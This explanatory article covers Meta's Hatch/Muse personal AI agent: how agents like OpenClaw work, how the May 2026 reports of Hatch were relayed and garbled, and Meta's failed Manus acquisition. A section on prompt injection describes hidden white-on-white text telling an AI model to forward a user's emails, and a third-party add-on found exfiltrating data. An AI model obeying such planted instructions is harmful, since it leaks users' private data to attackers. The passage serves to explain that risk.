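# Meta's Hatch assistant, as reported in May 2026 and as released

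## What are Muse Spark, OpenClaw and an AI agent?

On 5 May 2026 the Financial Times and the technology news site The Information reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was building an AI agent for its more than three billion users. The agent, which Meta's staff called Hatch, was meant to be a consumer version of OpenClaw, a free personal agent that had become a craze among programmers over the winter. Meta released it in the United States as Muse on 8 September 2026.

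An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools, such as a browser or an email account. A language model takes in text, and in many cases images and sound, and produces text. A plain chatbot shows that text to the user, so someone who wants help with a booking gets advice on how to make one. An agent sends some of the text to other software, which acts on it.

### How an agent carries out a request

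Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, describes the usual design. The program sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model replies with text, a request to use a tool, or both. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, and the user receives that reply as the answer.

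Suppose someone asks for a table for four near the office on Friday evening. An agent with access to a calendar and a browser might go through these steps:

1. The program sends the request to the model. The model's output is a request to read Friday's calendar entries.
2. The program fetches the entries, which show a meeting until half past six. The model's next output is a request to open a booking site and search for tables from seven o'clock.
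3. The browser returns the text of the results page. One restaurant has a table at 7.15 and another has one at nine. The model produces a request to fill in the form for 7.15.
4. Sending the form commits the user to something, so the program pauses and asks for approval. The user agrees, the program sends the form, and the site returns a confirmation number.
5. The model produces a sentence with the restaurant, the time and the number. It contains no tool request, so the loop ends.

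The model only produces requests to use the browser, and the surrounding program either runs them or refuses. Developers can therefore add a check before a request runs. Anthropic's kit lets them approve some tools in advance, block others, or require a person's consent each time. When the program refuses a request, it returns the refusal to the model as the tool's result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

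Errors go back to the model in the same way. If someone else had taken the 7.15 table, the site would have returned an error, and the model's next request might have been for the table at nine. A simple question may need only one or two rounds, while a long job can take dozens of tool calls. A vague job may have no obvious end. Anthropic's kit sets no limit on rounds or spending unless the developer adds one, and the guide recommends a budget. The default limit in OpenClaw's *Agent loop* is 48 hours for each attempt.

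Restaurants and shops may not want customers who use AI agents. Resy, a restaurant reservation service, has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

### Memory, scheduled work and accounts

The loop explains how an agent handles a single errand, but a personal assistant also has to remember facts from one week to the next, which the model does not do by itself. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the program writes notes into ordinary text files on the user's computer, and the model has no other memory. One file holds the user's preferences and relationships, another holds lasting facts and decisions, and a dated file holds each day's notes. The program gives the model the first two at the start of every session. If the user mentions that a friend cannot eat nuts and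 the program writes it down, that fact can affect a restaurant search a month later. The user can open the file and correct it.

Scheduled work lets an agent start without a new message from the user. OpenClaw's *Automation* describes two main ways to do this. One is a job that runs at an exact time, such as a report at nine every morning. The other is a "heartbeat", in which the program starts a new round of the loop every 30 minutes by default and has the model check the inbox, the calendar and any notifications. Such an agent could keep looking for a cancellation at a restaurant that was full on Monday. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes similar behaviour in the released agent, which keeps working after the user closes the app and returns to the user when something changes or when it needs approval.

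Both features are of little use unless the agent can get into the user's accounts. It needs passwords or equivalent access keys for email, calendars and any other service the task requires. Permission can be limited, for example to reading mail without sending it, but the assistant is then less useful. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly told The Register that agents have to read files, use credentials and run commands to be useful, and that this means making holes in boundaries that the security industry had spent decades building.

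### What OpenClaw is and why it spread

OpenClaw is open-source software, so anyone may read, copy and change its code. It has no language model of its own, so the user picks one from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenClaw connects the model to the files and programs on a computer and to a chat app, usually WhatsApp or Telegram, where the user gives it instructions. OpenClaw's home page lists tasks such as sorting an inbox, sending emails, managing a calendar and checking in for flights.

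Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who joined OpenAI in February 2026, created OpenClaw. He wrote on the OpenClaw blog that it runs wherever the user chooses, whether on a laptop, a home server or a rented server. Many early users ran it day and night on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer. The language model usually runs on the servers of the company that sells access to it, so "local" refers mainly to the agent and its notes.

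Deni Ellis Béchard tried the agent for Scientific American's *OpenClaw* and asked it to transcribe some voice memos. It found transcription software online, installed it and saved the transcripts to a document on the desktop. Béchard then asked it to set up whatever it needed to make phone calls, and to call when it was ready. The phone rang as Béchard was finishing the article. Nobody had programmed either task in advance, which was a major way OpenClaw differed from older assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which carry out a fixed set of commands.

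Steinberger published the first version in late November 2025, as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. Anthropic objected to an early name, Clawdbot, because it sounded like Claude. Steinberger changed it to Moltbot and then, a few days later at the end of January, to OpenClaw. By then the project's pages had drawn two million visitors in one week. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that in less than three months the project had attracted 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. A star is closer to a bookmark than to an installation, so these figures measure interest, mostly among programmers, and are a poor guide to how many people used the agent every day.

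OpenClaw became popular partly because it was free, worked from chat apps that people already had open, and kept its notes on the user's own machine when most assistants kept them in a company's cloud. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, links its popularity to Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network where only AI agents were meant to post, and which soon filled with manifestos and musings on consciousness.

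OpenClaw's home page now names a non-profit organisation as the project's steward. Steinberger had said in February that the project would move to an independent foundation with OpenAI's support. Babu, reporting for Reuters on 5 May, described OpenClaw as "owned by OpenAI", which appears to be wrong.

### Why most people could not use it

In May 2026, OpenClaw's setup instructions gave a total time of about five minutes, but a newcomer would have needed much longer. The user first needed a recent enough version of Node.js, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. They then needed an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a company's language model and lets the company charge for its use. They installed OpenClaw by typing commands into a terminal, a text-only window that most computer owners never open. Linking the agent to Telegram required another secret code.

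To keep OpenClaw running, users needed a computer that stayed on and enough ease with the terminal to edit configuration files by hand, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. The guide also warns that something will eventually break. One of the project's maintainers, who goes by Shadow, advised people who couldn't use a command line to avoid the software, saying it was too dangerous for them.

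Other companies saw this opportunity before Meta's plans became public. During the Super Bowl in February, AI.com advertised a version of OpenClaw that needed no technical skills, though Willison found that visitors to its site could only reserve a name, and thought the product looked like "vaporware". OpenClaw itself has since become easier to install. Its *Getting started* page now offers a single-command quick start, and Windows users can get a desktop app. Even so, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) still described such agents in September as popular with programmers but not yet widely used.

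### Prompt injection and virtual machines

Shadow's warning makes more sense with two technical ideas in hand, and both matter for Meta's agent as well.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. It works because web pages and emails reach the model as text alongside the user's instructions, and no known method reliably keeps the model from following the attacker's. Meta's *Prompt Guard*, the documentation for a set of filters against such attacks, similarly defines them as inputs that exploit this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. In the restaurant example, someone might add a line to a listing, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI assistant to forward the user's last ten emails to a certain address. A human visitor would not see the line, but the browser tool would return it with the rest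 of the page. The model might then output a request to forward the emails, whereas a chatbot with no tools could at worst give a bad answer.

Cisco's security researchers tested a third-party OpenClaw add-on and found that it used prompt injection and sent data out without the user's knowledge. When Steinberger announced the name OpenClaw, he called prompt injection an unsolved problem across the industry and advised users to choose strong models. Better models help, but Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that the model, like many of its rivals, is susceptible to such attacks when it works as an agent.

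A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system and files. One physical server can run many of them while keeping each apart from the rest, which limits the damage when something goes wrong. If an agent on someone's laptop installs a transcription tool that turns out to contain a virus, the virus may be able to reach family photographs and saved passwords. On a virtual machine, the virus can normally reach only what is on that machine, and the owner can delete it and start another. Meta gives every user of Muse a separate virtual machine in its cloud. However, this separation does little to protect the accounts a user has connected, because an agent with permission to send email can send the wrong email from a virtual machine as easily as from a laptop.

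### Muse Spark and Meta AI

Muse is the agent, and Muse Spark is the language model that powers it. Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division that Meta set up in 2025 under Alexandr Wang, released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, four weeks before the reports about Hatch. Meta did not release the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that people would need to run it on their own machines, although anyone could download the weights of the company's earlier Llama models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta offered outside access only to selected partners. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the Muse family would include open models later. Muse Spark could use tools from the start, but Meta acknowledged that it lagged in long agentic tasks, which Hatch would have to do.

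Meta first used Muse Spark to run Meta AI, its existing chatbot. Meta AI was built into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, so Meta could offer it to billions of people without persuading them to install another app. It still had not become a serious rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT, partly because of the models behind it. Kahn recalls that critics widely panned Llama 4, released in April 2025, as a dud, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the response to the Llama family as middling, both among users and in independent rankings. Muse Spark immediately replaced Llama in the separate Meta AI app and on the Meta AI website, and Meta promised to bring it to the other four apps in the following weeks.

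## What did the two reports say?

Hannah Murphy of the Financial Times published first, at least three hours before Jyoti Mann of The Information. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans Advanced ‘Agentic’ AI Assistant for Consumers* (2026), a short summary of Murphy's article, is timestamped 7.26 pm UTC on Tuesday 5 May, and Mann's article appeared at 10.33 pm UTC (3.33 pm in California). Both journalists relied on unnamed sources. They agreed that Meta was building something like OpenClaw for ordinary users, and both linked the project to the pressure on Meta to show a return on its AI spending. Their details differed, and their accounts of how far the work had progressed are hard to reconcile.

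### The Financial Times

Murphy's opening lines, which appear in OODA Loop's *Meta plans advanced ‘agentic’ AI assistant for consumers*, contain three claims, each with its own attribution:

- Meta was building "agentic" tools for its more than three billion users. They included an advanced digital assistant that would run on Muse Spark. Murphy credited this to people familiar with the matter.
- A group of Meta's staff was already trying the assistant. One person familiar with the project told Murphy so.
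- The goal was a product similar to OpenClaw. This came from another insider.

Only the first claim came from more than one person. The three billion figure is the number of people who use Meta's apps, not a forecast of how many would use the assistant. Meta's own count for March was 3.56 billion people a day.

According to AI Directory, a site that lists AI products, the article also reported that Meta was considering whether to let people share health and financial details with the assistant if they chose to. One person involved in the project doubted that users would be comfortable doing so, and spoke of a "trust deficit". AI Directory attributes only the doubt to a source, so it is unclear how many people told Murphy about the idea, or how firm it was.

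According to PYMNTS's *Meta Develops Easy-to-Use AI Agent for Consumers*, Murphy also reported that Meta had outlined the project at a companywide meeting the week before. Meta had more than 77,900 employees at the end of March, so many people could have told a journalist after the meeting that the assistant existed. Far fewer would have known who was trying it, and Murphy had only one source for that detail.

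### The Information

Mann's article supplied the name Hatch and most of the technical detail. It opens with Meta's work on a consumer version of OpenClaw and a new shopping tool, citing people familiar with the efforts. The next claims come from only one of those people, who told The Information that Meta was training Hatch "with the goal of internal testing by the end of June" and was testing the agent on simulated websites, including copies of DoorDash, Etsy, Reddit, Yelp and Outlook. Mann added that the name might change at launch, which it did.

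Other outlets relayed the rest of the article. DigitalToday, a South Korean technology site, reported that Meta was working on Hatch's ability to decide when to act without an instruction, handle more information at once, and remember details from one conversation to the next. Hatch was running on two of Anthropic's Claude models, and Meta planned to replace them with Muse Spark at launch. dev.ua's *Meta is creating an AI agent called Hatch* cites one source for the use of Claude and another for the planned switch, which would mean that at least two people had discussed the agent's model with Mann.

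The shopping tool was a separate product from Hatch. Meta wanted to build it into Instagram, where it would compete with TikTok Shop, and aimed to launch it before the fourth quarter (by the end of September). The only date Mann gave for Hatch was the June target for testing. Several outlets later confused the two.

### Was the staff test under way or still to come?

Murphy reported on 5 May that Meta staff were already trying the assistant. Mann reported the same day that Meta hoped to reach internal testing by the end of June.

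Both claims could be right. A few people close to a project often use an early version for weeks before the company opens it to more of its staff, and Murphy's source may have been describing that early use while Mann's was describing the wider opening. Murphy's phrase, "a group of staff", could mean a few people or several hundred. One of the two sources may also have been mistaken or out of date, since each claim rested on a single person.

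A third possibility is that Murphy's source meant another agent. Meta's employees already had one called MyClaw, which they used to find work files, summarise posts on internal forums and get technical advice, according to Wallstreetcn's *Meta Platforms Bets on AI Agents* (2026). This seems less likely, because MyClaw was an office tool and the assistant in Murphy's article was for the public to use for everyday tasks.

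Reuters then changed the June target. Babu wrote in the agency's story that evening that Meta had "the goal of completing internal testing by the end of June". Mann had not written "completing", and the original more naturally means that testing would start by then. The word may have been added because Babu's story had just relayed Murphy's claim that staff were testing the assistant, and a target date for a test already running sounds like its end date.

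The word makes the two reports agree, but it also makes Hatch look further along than Mann's source had suggested. A company that finishes internal tests in June might launch in the summer, but one that starts them in June probably has months of work left. Other outlets disagreed on this. Wallstreetcn and MediaPost's *Meta Reportedly Developing Agentic Assistant For Social Media Users* both reported that Meta would complete the tests by the end of June. Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’* said the agent would be ready for internal testing by then, which is closer to Mann's text. The Decoder's *Google and Meta race to build personal AI agents* said only that it was "set for internal testing".

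The two reports are consistent about the language model, although Murphy named Muse Spark and Mann named Claude. Murphy wrote that Muse Spark "will" power the assistant, and Mann reported that Meta would switch from Claude to Muse Spark at launch. Babu's version dropped the future tense and described an assistant "powered by" Muse Spark, so someone who read only Reuters could have concluded that the agent already ran on Meta's own model.

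Murphy and Mann were very probably writing about the same agent. MediaPost treated the two as one project, while Babu was more careful and introduced Mann's findings with the word "separately". Murphy and Mann both described a consumer agent in the style of OpenClaw that would run on Muse Spark, and it would be odd for Meta to build two of those at once. Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken to investors about a single personal agent only days earlier.

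### What Zuckerberg had already said

Zuckerberg described that agent on 29 April, six days before the reports, on Meta's first-quarter results call. The transcript, Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), shows that much of the story was already public. In the prepared remarks, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was building a personal agent to help people achieve "the diverse goals in their lives" and a second agent for businesses. Meta wanted to deliver agents that understand a person's goals and then work on them day and night.

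Ross Sandler, an analyst at Barclays, asked how OpenClaw and similar products were changing Meta's plans. Zuckerberg replied that they gave "a very exciting glimpse" of what should be possible but were still "pretty rough". He guessed that between hundreds of thousands and a few million people could set up OpenClaw. Meta wanted a more polished version for billions of people, one that "just works", with the infrastructure already in place. He added that this had been the main focus of Meta's AI lab from its first day.

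Zuckerberg's own statements therefore supported the claim, which Murphy credited to one unnamed insider, that Meta wanted a product similar to OpenClaw. They also supported part of Mann's account of the models. Zuckerberg said that Meta's product teams had been making prototypes with the company's older models or with other companies' models through APIs, and that Muse Spark now allowed them to build on Meta's own. He did not mention Anthropic or Claude, but a Hatch that ran on Claude in the spring and on Muse Spark at launch would fit his description.

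Zuckerberg would not give a date. When Justin Post of Bank of America asked how often new products would appear over the next nine months, Zuckerberg answered that Meta cared more about quality than about hitting a particular week. He said there were many agents, but not many "that I would want to give to my mother". Ron Josey of Citigroup asked whether the personal agent was a short-term or a medium-term goal. Zuckerberg called 2026 a key period for establishing agents as the way people use AI, and said he expected the models behind them to keep improving for a very long time.

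Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, also described a consumer agent "that can work for you and help you get things done", and said it might eventually earn money through commissions and a premium version. The plan also included Meta's AI glasses, which Zuckerberg hoped would go from answering questions to being a personal agent that stays with the wearer all day. On a later call with analysts, Li described the glasses as the best form for using agents but "very early", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI agent plans reportedly include an OpenClaw competitor*.

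Zuckerberg told investors about testing only on the business side, where Meta was already trying an early version and companies' AI agents were handling ten million conversations a week. He didn't mention a trial of the personal agent, so that trial was news on 5 May. So were the name Hatch, the June target, the simulated websites, the launch date for the shopping tool and the idea of collecting health and financial details. Murphy and Mann got all of this from unnamed people, and Zuckerberg's remarks didn't confirm any of it.

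Meta did not immediately respond to requests for comment from Reuters or PYMNTS. Companies often don't respond to questions about unreleased products, and Meta's silence is neither a confirmation nor a denial. Google declined to comment that month when Business Insider reported on Remy, a personal agent that Google was testing with its employees.

### How the story changed in retelling

The Information and the Financial Times sell their articles to subscribers, so many people will have read the story in someone else's summary. Some summaries were careful. The Decoder's, for instance, distinguished Hatch from the shopping tool and gave the right date for each. In others, the errors got worse from one version to the next.

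The shopping tool's launch date changed most often from outlet to outlet. Mann reported that Meta aimed to launch it before the fourth quarter. The launch was planned for the fourth quarter according to dev.ua, and for the end of 2026 according to MediaPost. Wallstreetcn printed both "in Q4" and "before the fourth quarter" in the same article. These small slips in wording move the deadline from the end of September to as late as the end of December.

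A more serious error was giving Hatch the shopping tool's date. New Claw Times' *Meta Building OpenClaw-Style Agent for 3 Billion Users, Targeting Q4 2026 Launch* did this in its headline, although the article correctly described a separate shopping tool due before the fourth quarter. Engadget treated the two products as one, reporting that Instagram users would shop through Hatch and that Meta would launch all the new tools "closer to the end of the year". StreamingMeme's *Meta builds consumer AI agent OpenClaw, plus shopping tool Hatch* (2026) mixed up the names, calling Meta's agent OpenClaw and the shopping tool Hatch.

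Trend Hunter, a site about consumer trends, went furthest by announcing a launch in its headline. It published *Meta Launches Its Hatch AI Agent* (2026) on 14 May, almost four months before Meta launched anything of the kind. In the article's first sentence, Meta is only "reportedly developing" the agent. The article cites Engadget and, like Engadget, mixes Hatch with the shopping tool, but Trend Hunter added the claim of a launch itself, since Engadget had told readers to expect a wait. Trend Hunter discloses that it wrote the article with the help of AI, but it is unknown whether the software or an editor wrote the headline.

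Shopifreaks' *Meta is building an AI shopping tool in Instagram* (2026) presented the list of simulated websites as tasks Hatch would do for its users, such as ordering food on DoorDash, buying gifts on Etsy and managing email in Outlook. Mann's source had named those sites as places to test the agent. A company can test an agent on a copy of DoorDash without having permission for it to place orders on the real site, so the list was weak evidence about the finished product.

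The other change concerns Zuckerberg's words. DigitalToday quoted him as saying on the April call that tools like OpenClaw are popular with enthusiasts but too complex for ordinary users. Meta's transcript contains no such sentence. Zuckerberg did make the point at greater length, but DigitalToday's wording is much closer to a line Gizmodo quotes from Mann's article, which calls OpenClaw "far too complicated for most non-technical users". DigitalToday probably mistook Mann's paraphrase for a quotation, or lost the difference in translation.

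Reuters corrected one of its mistakes in a copy of the story dated 4 June. *Meta Plans Personalized Agentic AI Assistants for Users* (Babu, 2026) now described OpenClaw as an open-source project supported by OpenAI, rather than as OpenAI's property. Reuters kept the line about "completing" internal testing and the statement that the Financial Times had reported the news "on Tuesday", which under the new date meant 2 June, four weeks after Murphy's article.

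## What happened to Meta's attempts to buy an agent?

In the months before the May reports, Meta tried three times to enter the AI agent business through acquisitions or hiring. At the end of December 2025 it bought Manus, a Singapore company with Chinese founders that already sold an agent, but the Chinese government later ordered Meta to give it up. Early in 2026 Mark Zuckerberg tried to recruit Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, who chose OpenAI instead. In March Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for agents that had no agent of its own.

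### Zuckerberg's approach to Steinberger

Steinberger described Meta's approach while he was still deciding, in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview published as *Transcript for OpenClaw*. Zuckerberg messaged him on WhatsApp to ask when they could have a call. Steinberger, who dislikes calendar entries, proposed talking immediately, and Zuckerberg asked for ten minutes to finish some coding. They then argued for about ten minutes over whether Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex was the better AI tool for programmers.

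Zuckerberg and a colleague also spent a week trying OpenClaw and sending Steinberger praise and complaints. The transcript names the colleague as "Ned", probably a mishearing of Nat Friedman, head of product at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Steinberger took the messages as a sign that they cared about the work, and said he hadn't had the same from OpenAI.

Steinberger was also drawn to OpenAI because he loved its technology, and he called himself an unpaid promoter of Codex. The company had tempted him with very fast computing, at a speed he could not disclose, and was already paying for some of OpenClaw's model use. The project was losing $10,000 to $20,000 a month. Steinberger could have raised money for his own company, but he had already run one for 13 years and did not want to do it again. He also expected a conflict of interest, because a company would be tempted to reserve features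 such as audit logs for paying customers.

His condition for both Meta and OpenAI was that OpenClaw stay open source. He suggested an arrangement like Google's, which gives away the code for Chromium and builds Chrome on top of it.

That condition limited what Meta could have bought. The podcast labels this part of the interview "Acquisition offers from OpenAI and Meta", but Steinberger mentioned no price, and most of what he described sounds like a job offer. Meta did not need to pay for the code, because OpenClaw's MIT licence lets companies use it for free and sell what they build from it. A deal would have given Meta Steinberger himself, his ideas for the next version, and his standing among the programmers who had made OpenClaw so popular. It would also have kept him from joining OpenAI.

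Steinberger announced on 15 February that he was joining OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). On his blog, steipete, he wrote that he wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use". He said this would take access to the newest models and research, as well as more thought about safety, and he believed that joining OpenAI was the fastest way to do it. Zuckerberg applied a similar standard in April, when he told investors that there were few agents he would want to give to his mother.

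The blog post explains why Steinberger chose OpenAI but does not mention Meta or Zuckerberg's offer. Meta's models may have been part of the reason he declined. Muse Spark was almost two months from release, and the company's latest public models were from the poorly received Llama 4 family. However, Steinberger had seen unreleased research during a week of meetings with the major labs in San Francisco, so he may have known more about Meta's next model than the public did.

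Meta ended up using Steinberger's ideas anyway. After Meta released Muse, users noticed that some of its system files had the same names and contents as OpenClaw's. Friedman replied that Meta had built Muse from scratch but that OpenClaw had "heavily inspired" it, according to ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. One of the files, SOUL.md, describes an agent's personality, values and limits in ordinary language. Friedman said that Steinberger had got such things "exactly right".

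### Does OpenAI own OpenClaw?

OpenAI hired the creator of OpenClaw but does not own the project. Reuters wrongly reported in May that it did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time of the hire that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open-source project" with the company's support, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*.

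In a post from the summer of 2026, OpenClaw announced that it had become a 501(c)(3) foundation, the American tax category for charities. It has no shareholders, so no company can own it. OpenAI is one of several major donors, of which the University of Michigan is the largest. The foundation has hired ten full-time staff, and the code remains under the MIT licence. Reuters' later description of OpenAI as supporting an open-source project is therefore correct. It would also have been correct on 5 May, because Altman and Steinberger had both described that plan in February and neither had announced a sale.

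OpenAI still has more influence over OpenClaw than an ordinary donor would. Steinberger continues to make the decisions, "especially the technical ones", while working for OpenAI, where he leads a team called Claw Labs that works on improvements for both. OpenAI also helps pay for running models and has supplied a security tool. If OpenAI pushed the project in a direction other contributors disliked, those contributors could copy the code and continue under another name. Microsoft and Nvidia already build products on OpenClaw, so they would have a reason to help.

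Meta could have done the same, but chose to write its own agent. That gave it full control over the design, though it went without the fixes that OpenClaw's volunteers produce for free.

### Moltbook

Meta bought Moltbook on or shortly before 10 March 2026, less than a month after Steinberger's announcement. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* (2026) reported that Meta did not disclose the price and that the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, would join Meta Superintelligence Labs on 16 March. The site had opened only in late January.

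Moltbook was best known for the odd things agents posted on it, but Meta's stated interest was more practical. According to Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026), a Meta spokesperson praised the founders' "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory" and called it a novel step in a fast-moving field. Tech Newsday described a network where agents could verify their identities, find other agents and carry out tasks for their human owners.

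A directory like this would be useful for Meta's plans. Zuckerberg wanted an agent for each person and one for each business, and these agents would need a way to find each other. Someone's agent could look up a restaurant's agent, check that it belonged to the restaurant, and ask about a table without going through a website. This is a guess at Meta's purpose, since the spokesperson named no product. Meta may also have made the purchase mainly to hire two people who had very quickly built something popular with agents.

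Moltbook could not have replaced OpenClaw or Manus. It was a place for agents to meet, and the agents themselves came from elsewhere.

### What Meta bought with Manus

Manus would have given Meta a working agent with paying customers. It launched in March 2025 and could code an app, do market research or prepare a quarterly budget, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. Early demand was so high that people resold invitation codes. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) reports that eight months after the launch, Manus had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions.

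Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com. Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025.

Most reports put the price at about $2 billion, with some slightly lower and some slightly higher. That is roughly 20 times Manus's annual recurring revenue, a high price for a business whose agent was less than a year old. Meta was paying for the technology and the people who had made it. At the time, Meta called Manus "one of the leading autonomous general-purpose agents", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026), also on ChinaTechNews.com.

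The same article describes a personal agent that Manus launched in February 2026, while Meta owned the company. Users could instruct the agent entirely through a messaging app, much as OpenClaw's users did, but without setting up the software themselves. Manus started on Telegram, which competes with Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta therefore already owned something close to a consumer version of OpenClaw two months before Zuckerberg told investors that it was building one.

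### The Chinese order

China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January, ten days after the purchase (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*). The ministry was checking whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports, foreign investment and national security (Business Today, 2026). Manus executives reportedly faced restrictions on leaving the country during the review (The Online Citizen, *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry*, 2026).

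The decision came on 27 April from a different authority, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. Its office for reviewing the security of foreign investments issued a one-line notice that did not name Meta. The Commission would "prohibit foreign investment in Manus in accordance with laws and regulations", as translated in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026), and the parties had to withdraw from the transaction.

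China prohibited Meta's takeover of Manus under its Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in 2021. Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported use of the Measures to prohibit a foreign takeover in China's AI sector. The parties were also required to unwind what they had already done.

Meta had already owned Manus for four months when China ordered it to reverse the takeover, which is much harder than stopping one. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that Meta had described the two teams as already "deeply integrated". Some coverage was misleading on this point. Headlines about a "blocked" or "planned" acquisition can give the impression that the deal was still waiting for approval, and Business Today described it as reportedly nearing completion.

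### China's reasons and Meta's reply

Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) noted that the Commission gave no reason for its decision beyond citing laws and regulations. The best evidence of its reasons is the scope of the January assessment, which covered technology exports and national security. Bloomberg Law and ABC News both linked the order to concern in China about advanced technology going to the United States.

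There is a reasonable case for such a review. Engineers in Beijing and Wuhan had worked for the company that developed Manus, and its technology passed to an American competitor within months of the move to Singapore. If moving abroad were enough to avoid a review, any Chinese start-up could do the same to sell sensitive technology to foreign buyers, and the 2021 rules would have little effect. Many governments, including that of the United States, screen foreign takeovers for security risks.

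When Marketing-Interactive asked about the order for its article *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of AI start-up Manus*, Meta replied that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law". Meta has a reasonable case too. Manus was a Singapore company when Meta bought it, and had moved there openly months before the sale. The Chinese authorities announced their assessment only after the purchase, when the two companies had already begun to combine. A buyer can't plan for a veto that comes four months late with one line of explanation. Bloomberg Law expected the order to have a chilling effect on China's AI industry, where founders may now doubt whether they can sell to foreign buyers.

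The two positions do not directly contradict each other, because a government can prohibit a deal on national security grounds even if the buyer has broken no rule. China did not accuse Meta of an offence in its notice, and Meta did not address security in its reply. They probably disagree over what "applicable" means. China treated Manus as a Chinese project whose sale needed its consent, while Meta's statement does not make clear whether the company thought Chinese law applied to the sale of a Singapore business.

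Meta complied, whatever its view of the law. The reported travel restrictions suggest one reason, which is that the Chinese authorities still had power over Manus's executives even though the company was registered in Singapore.

### How Meta and Manus separated

The separation took more than three months. By 11 June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own employees to stop using the agent (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Manus's founders were then looking for $1 billion to buy the company back.

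Eight days later, the reported figure had doubled to $2 billion. *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026), citing The Information, reported that Manus's original investors planned to buy the company from Meta for that amount. These investors included the Chinese technology company Tencent and the investment firms HSG and ZhenFund. The two figures may describe the same plan, with the founders raising half the price and others providing the rest, or the plan may have changed. A $2 billion sale would have recovered roughly what Meta had paid. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which would have reversed its move to Singapore.

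On 11 August Manus told its users that it was returning to independence. It said it would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, the date of Meta's purchase, and gave them until 23 August to make copies. Manus attributed this to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" but did not name the requirements or the places. The starting date suggests that the deletion was meant to separate records from the period of Meta's ownership. Affected users who missed the deadline could lose more than seven months of work because of an order about who could own the company.

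Tencent and other original shareholders bought Manus back from Meta, and Manus has resumed independent operation, according to the headline of Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this a rare unwinding of a prominent cross-border technology deal.

In October, Manus announced more than $500 million in new funding. The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part. Manus did not disclose a valuation, but China Money Network cites earlier reports that the company was aiming for $4 billion, twice what Meta had agreed to pay. Manus plans to hire both in China and abroad. In *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*, Yu (2026) describes the attempt to build a business outside China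 as a failure and the new funding as a fresh start at home.

Meta's purchase of Manus failed, and Manus is now a well-funded competitor. Its new product, Cue, gives an agent its own phone number and a digital wallet with a spending limit that the user sets.

### Did the block lead to Hatch?

Meta had a working version of Hatch well before the Chinese order of 27 April, so it did not start building an agent because it had lost the one it bought. The reports about Hatch came out on 5 May, but Meta has said that its staff had used the agent since early 2026.

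Meta has an interest in making its product seem long-planned, but other evidence also suggests that work began before the order. Zuckerberg told investors on 29 April, two days after the order, that a personal agent had been the main focus of Meta's AI lab from its first day. By 5 May, according to Mann's source, Meta was already testing Hatch on copies of several well-known websites. Eight days would have been very little time to start a project, build those copies and begin training. Axios also called Muse "long-planned" in its headline on the day of the release.

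The review more plausibly influenced Meta than the order did. From 8 January the company knew it might lose Manus, and it could have started Hatch as insurance. "Early 2026" is too vague to show whether employees began using the agent before or after that date. A first version may not have taken long, since Steinberger said he made OpenClaw in three months while working on other projects.

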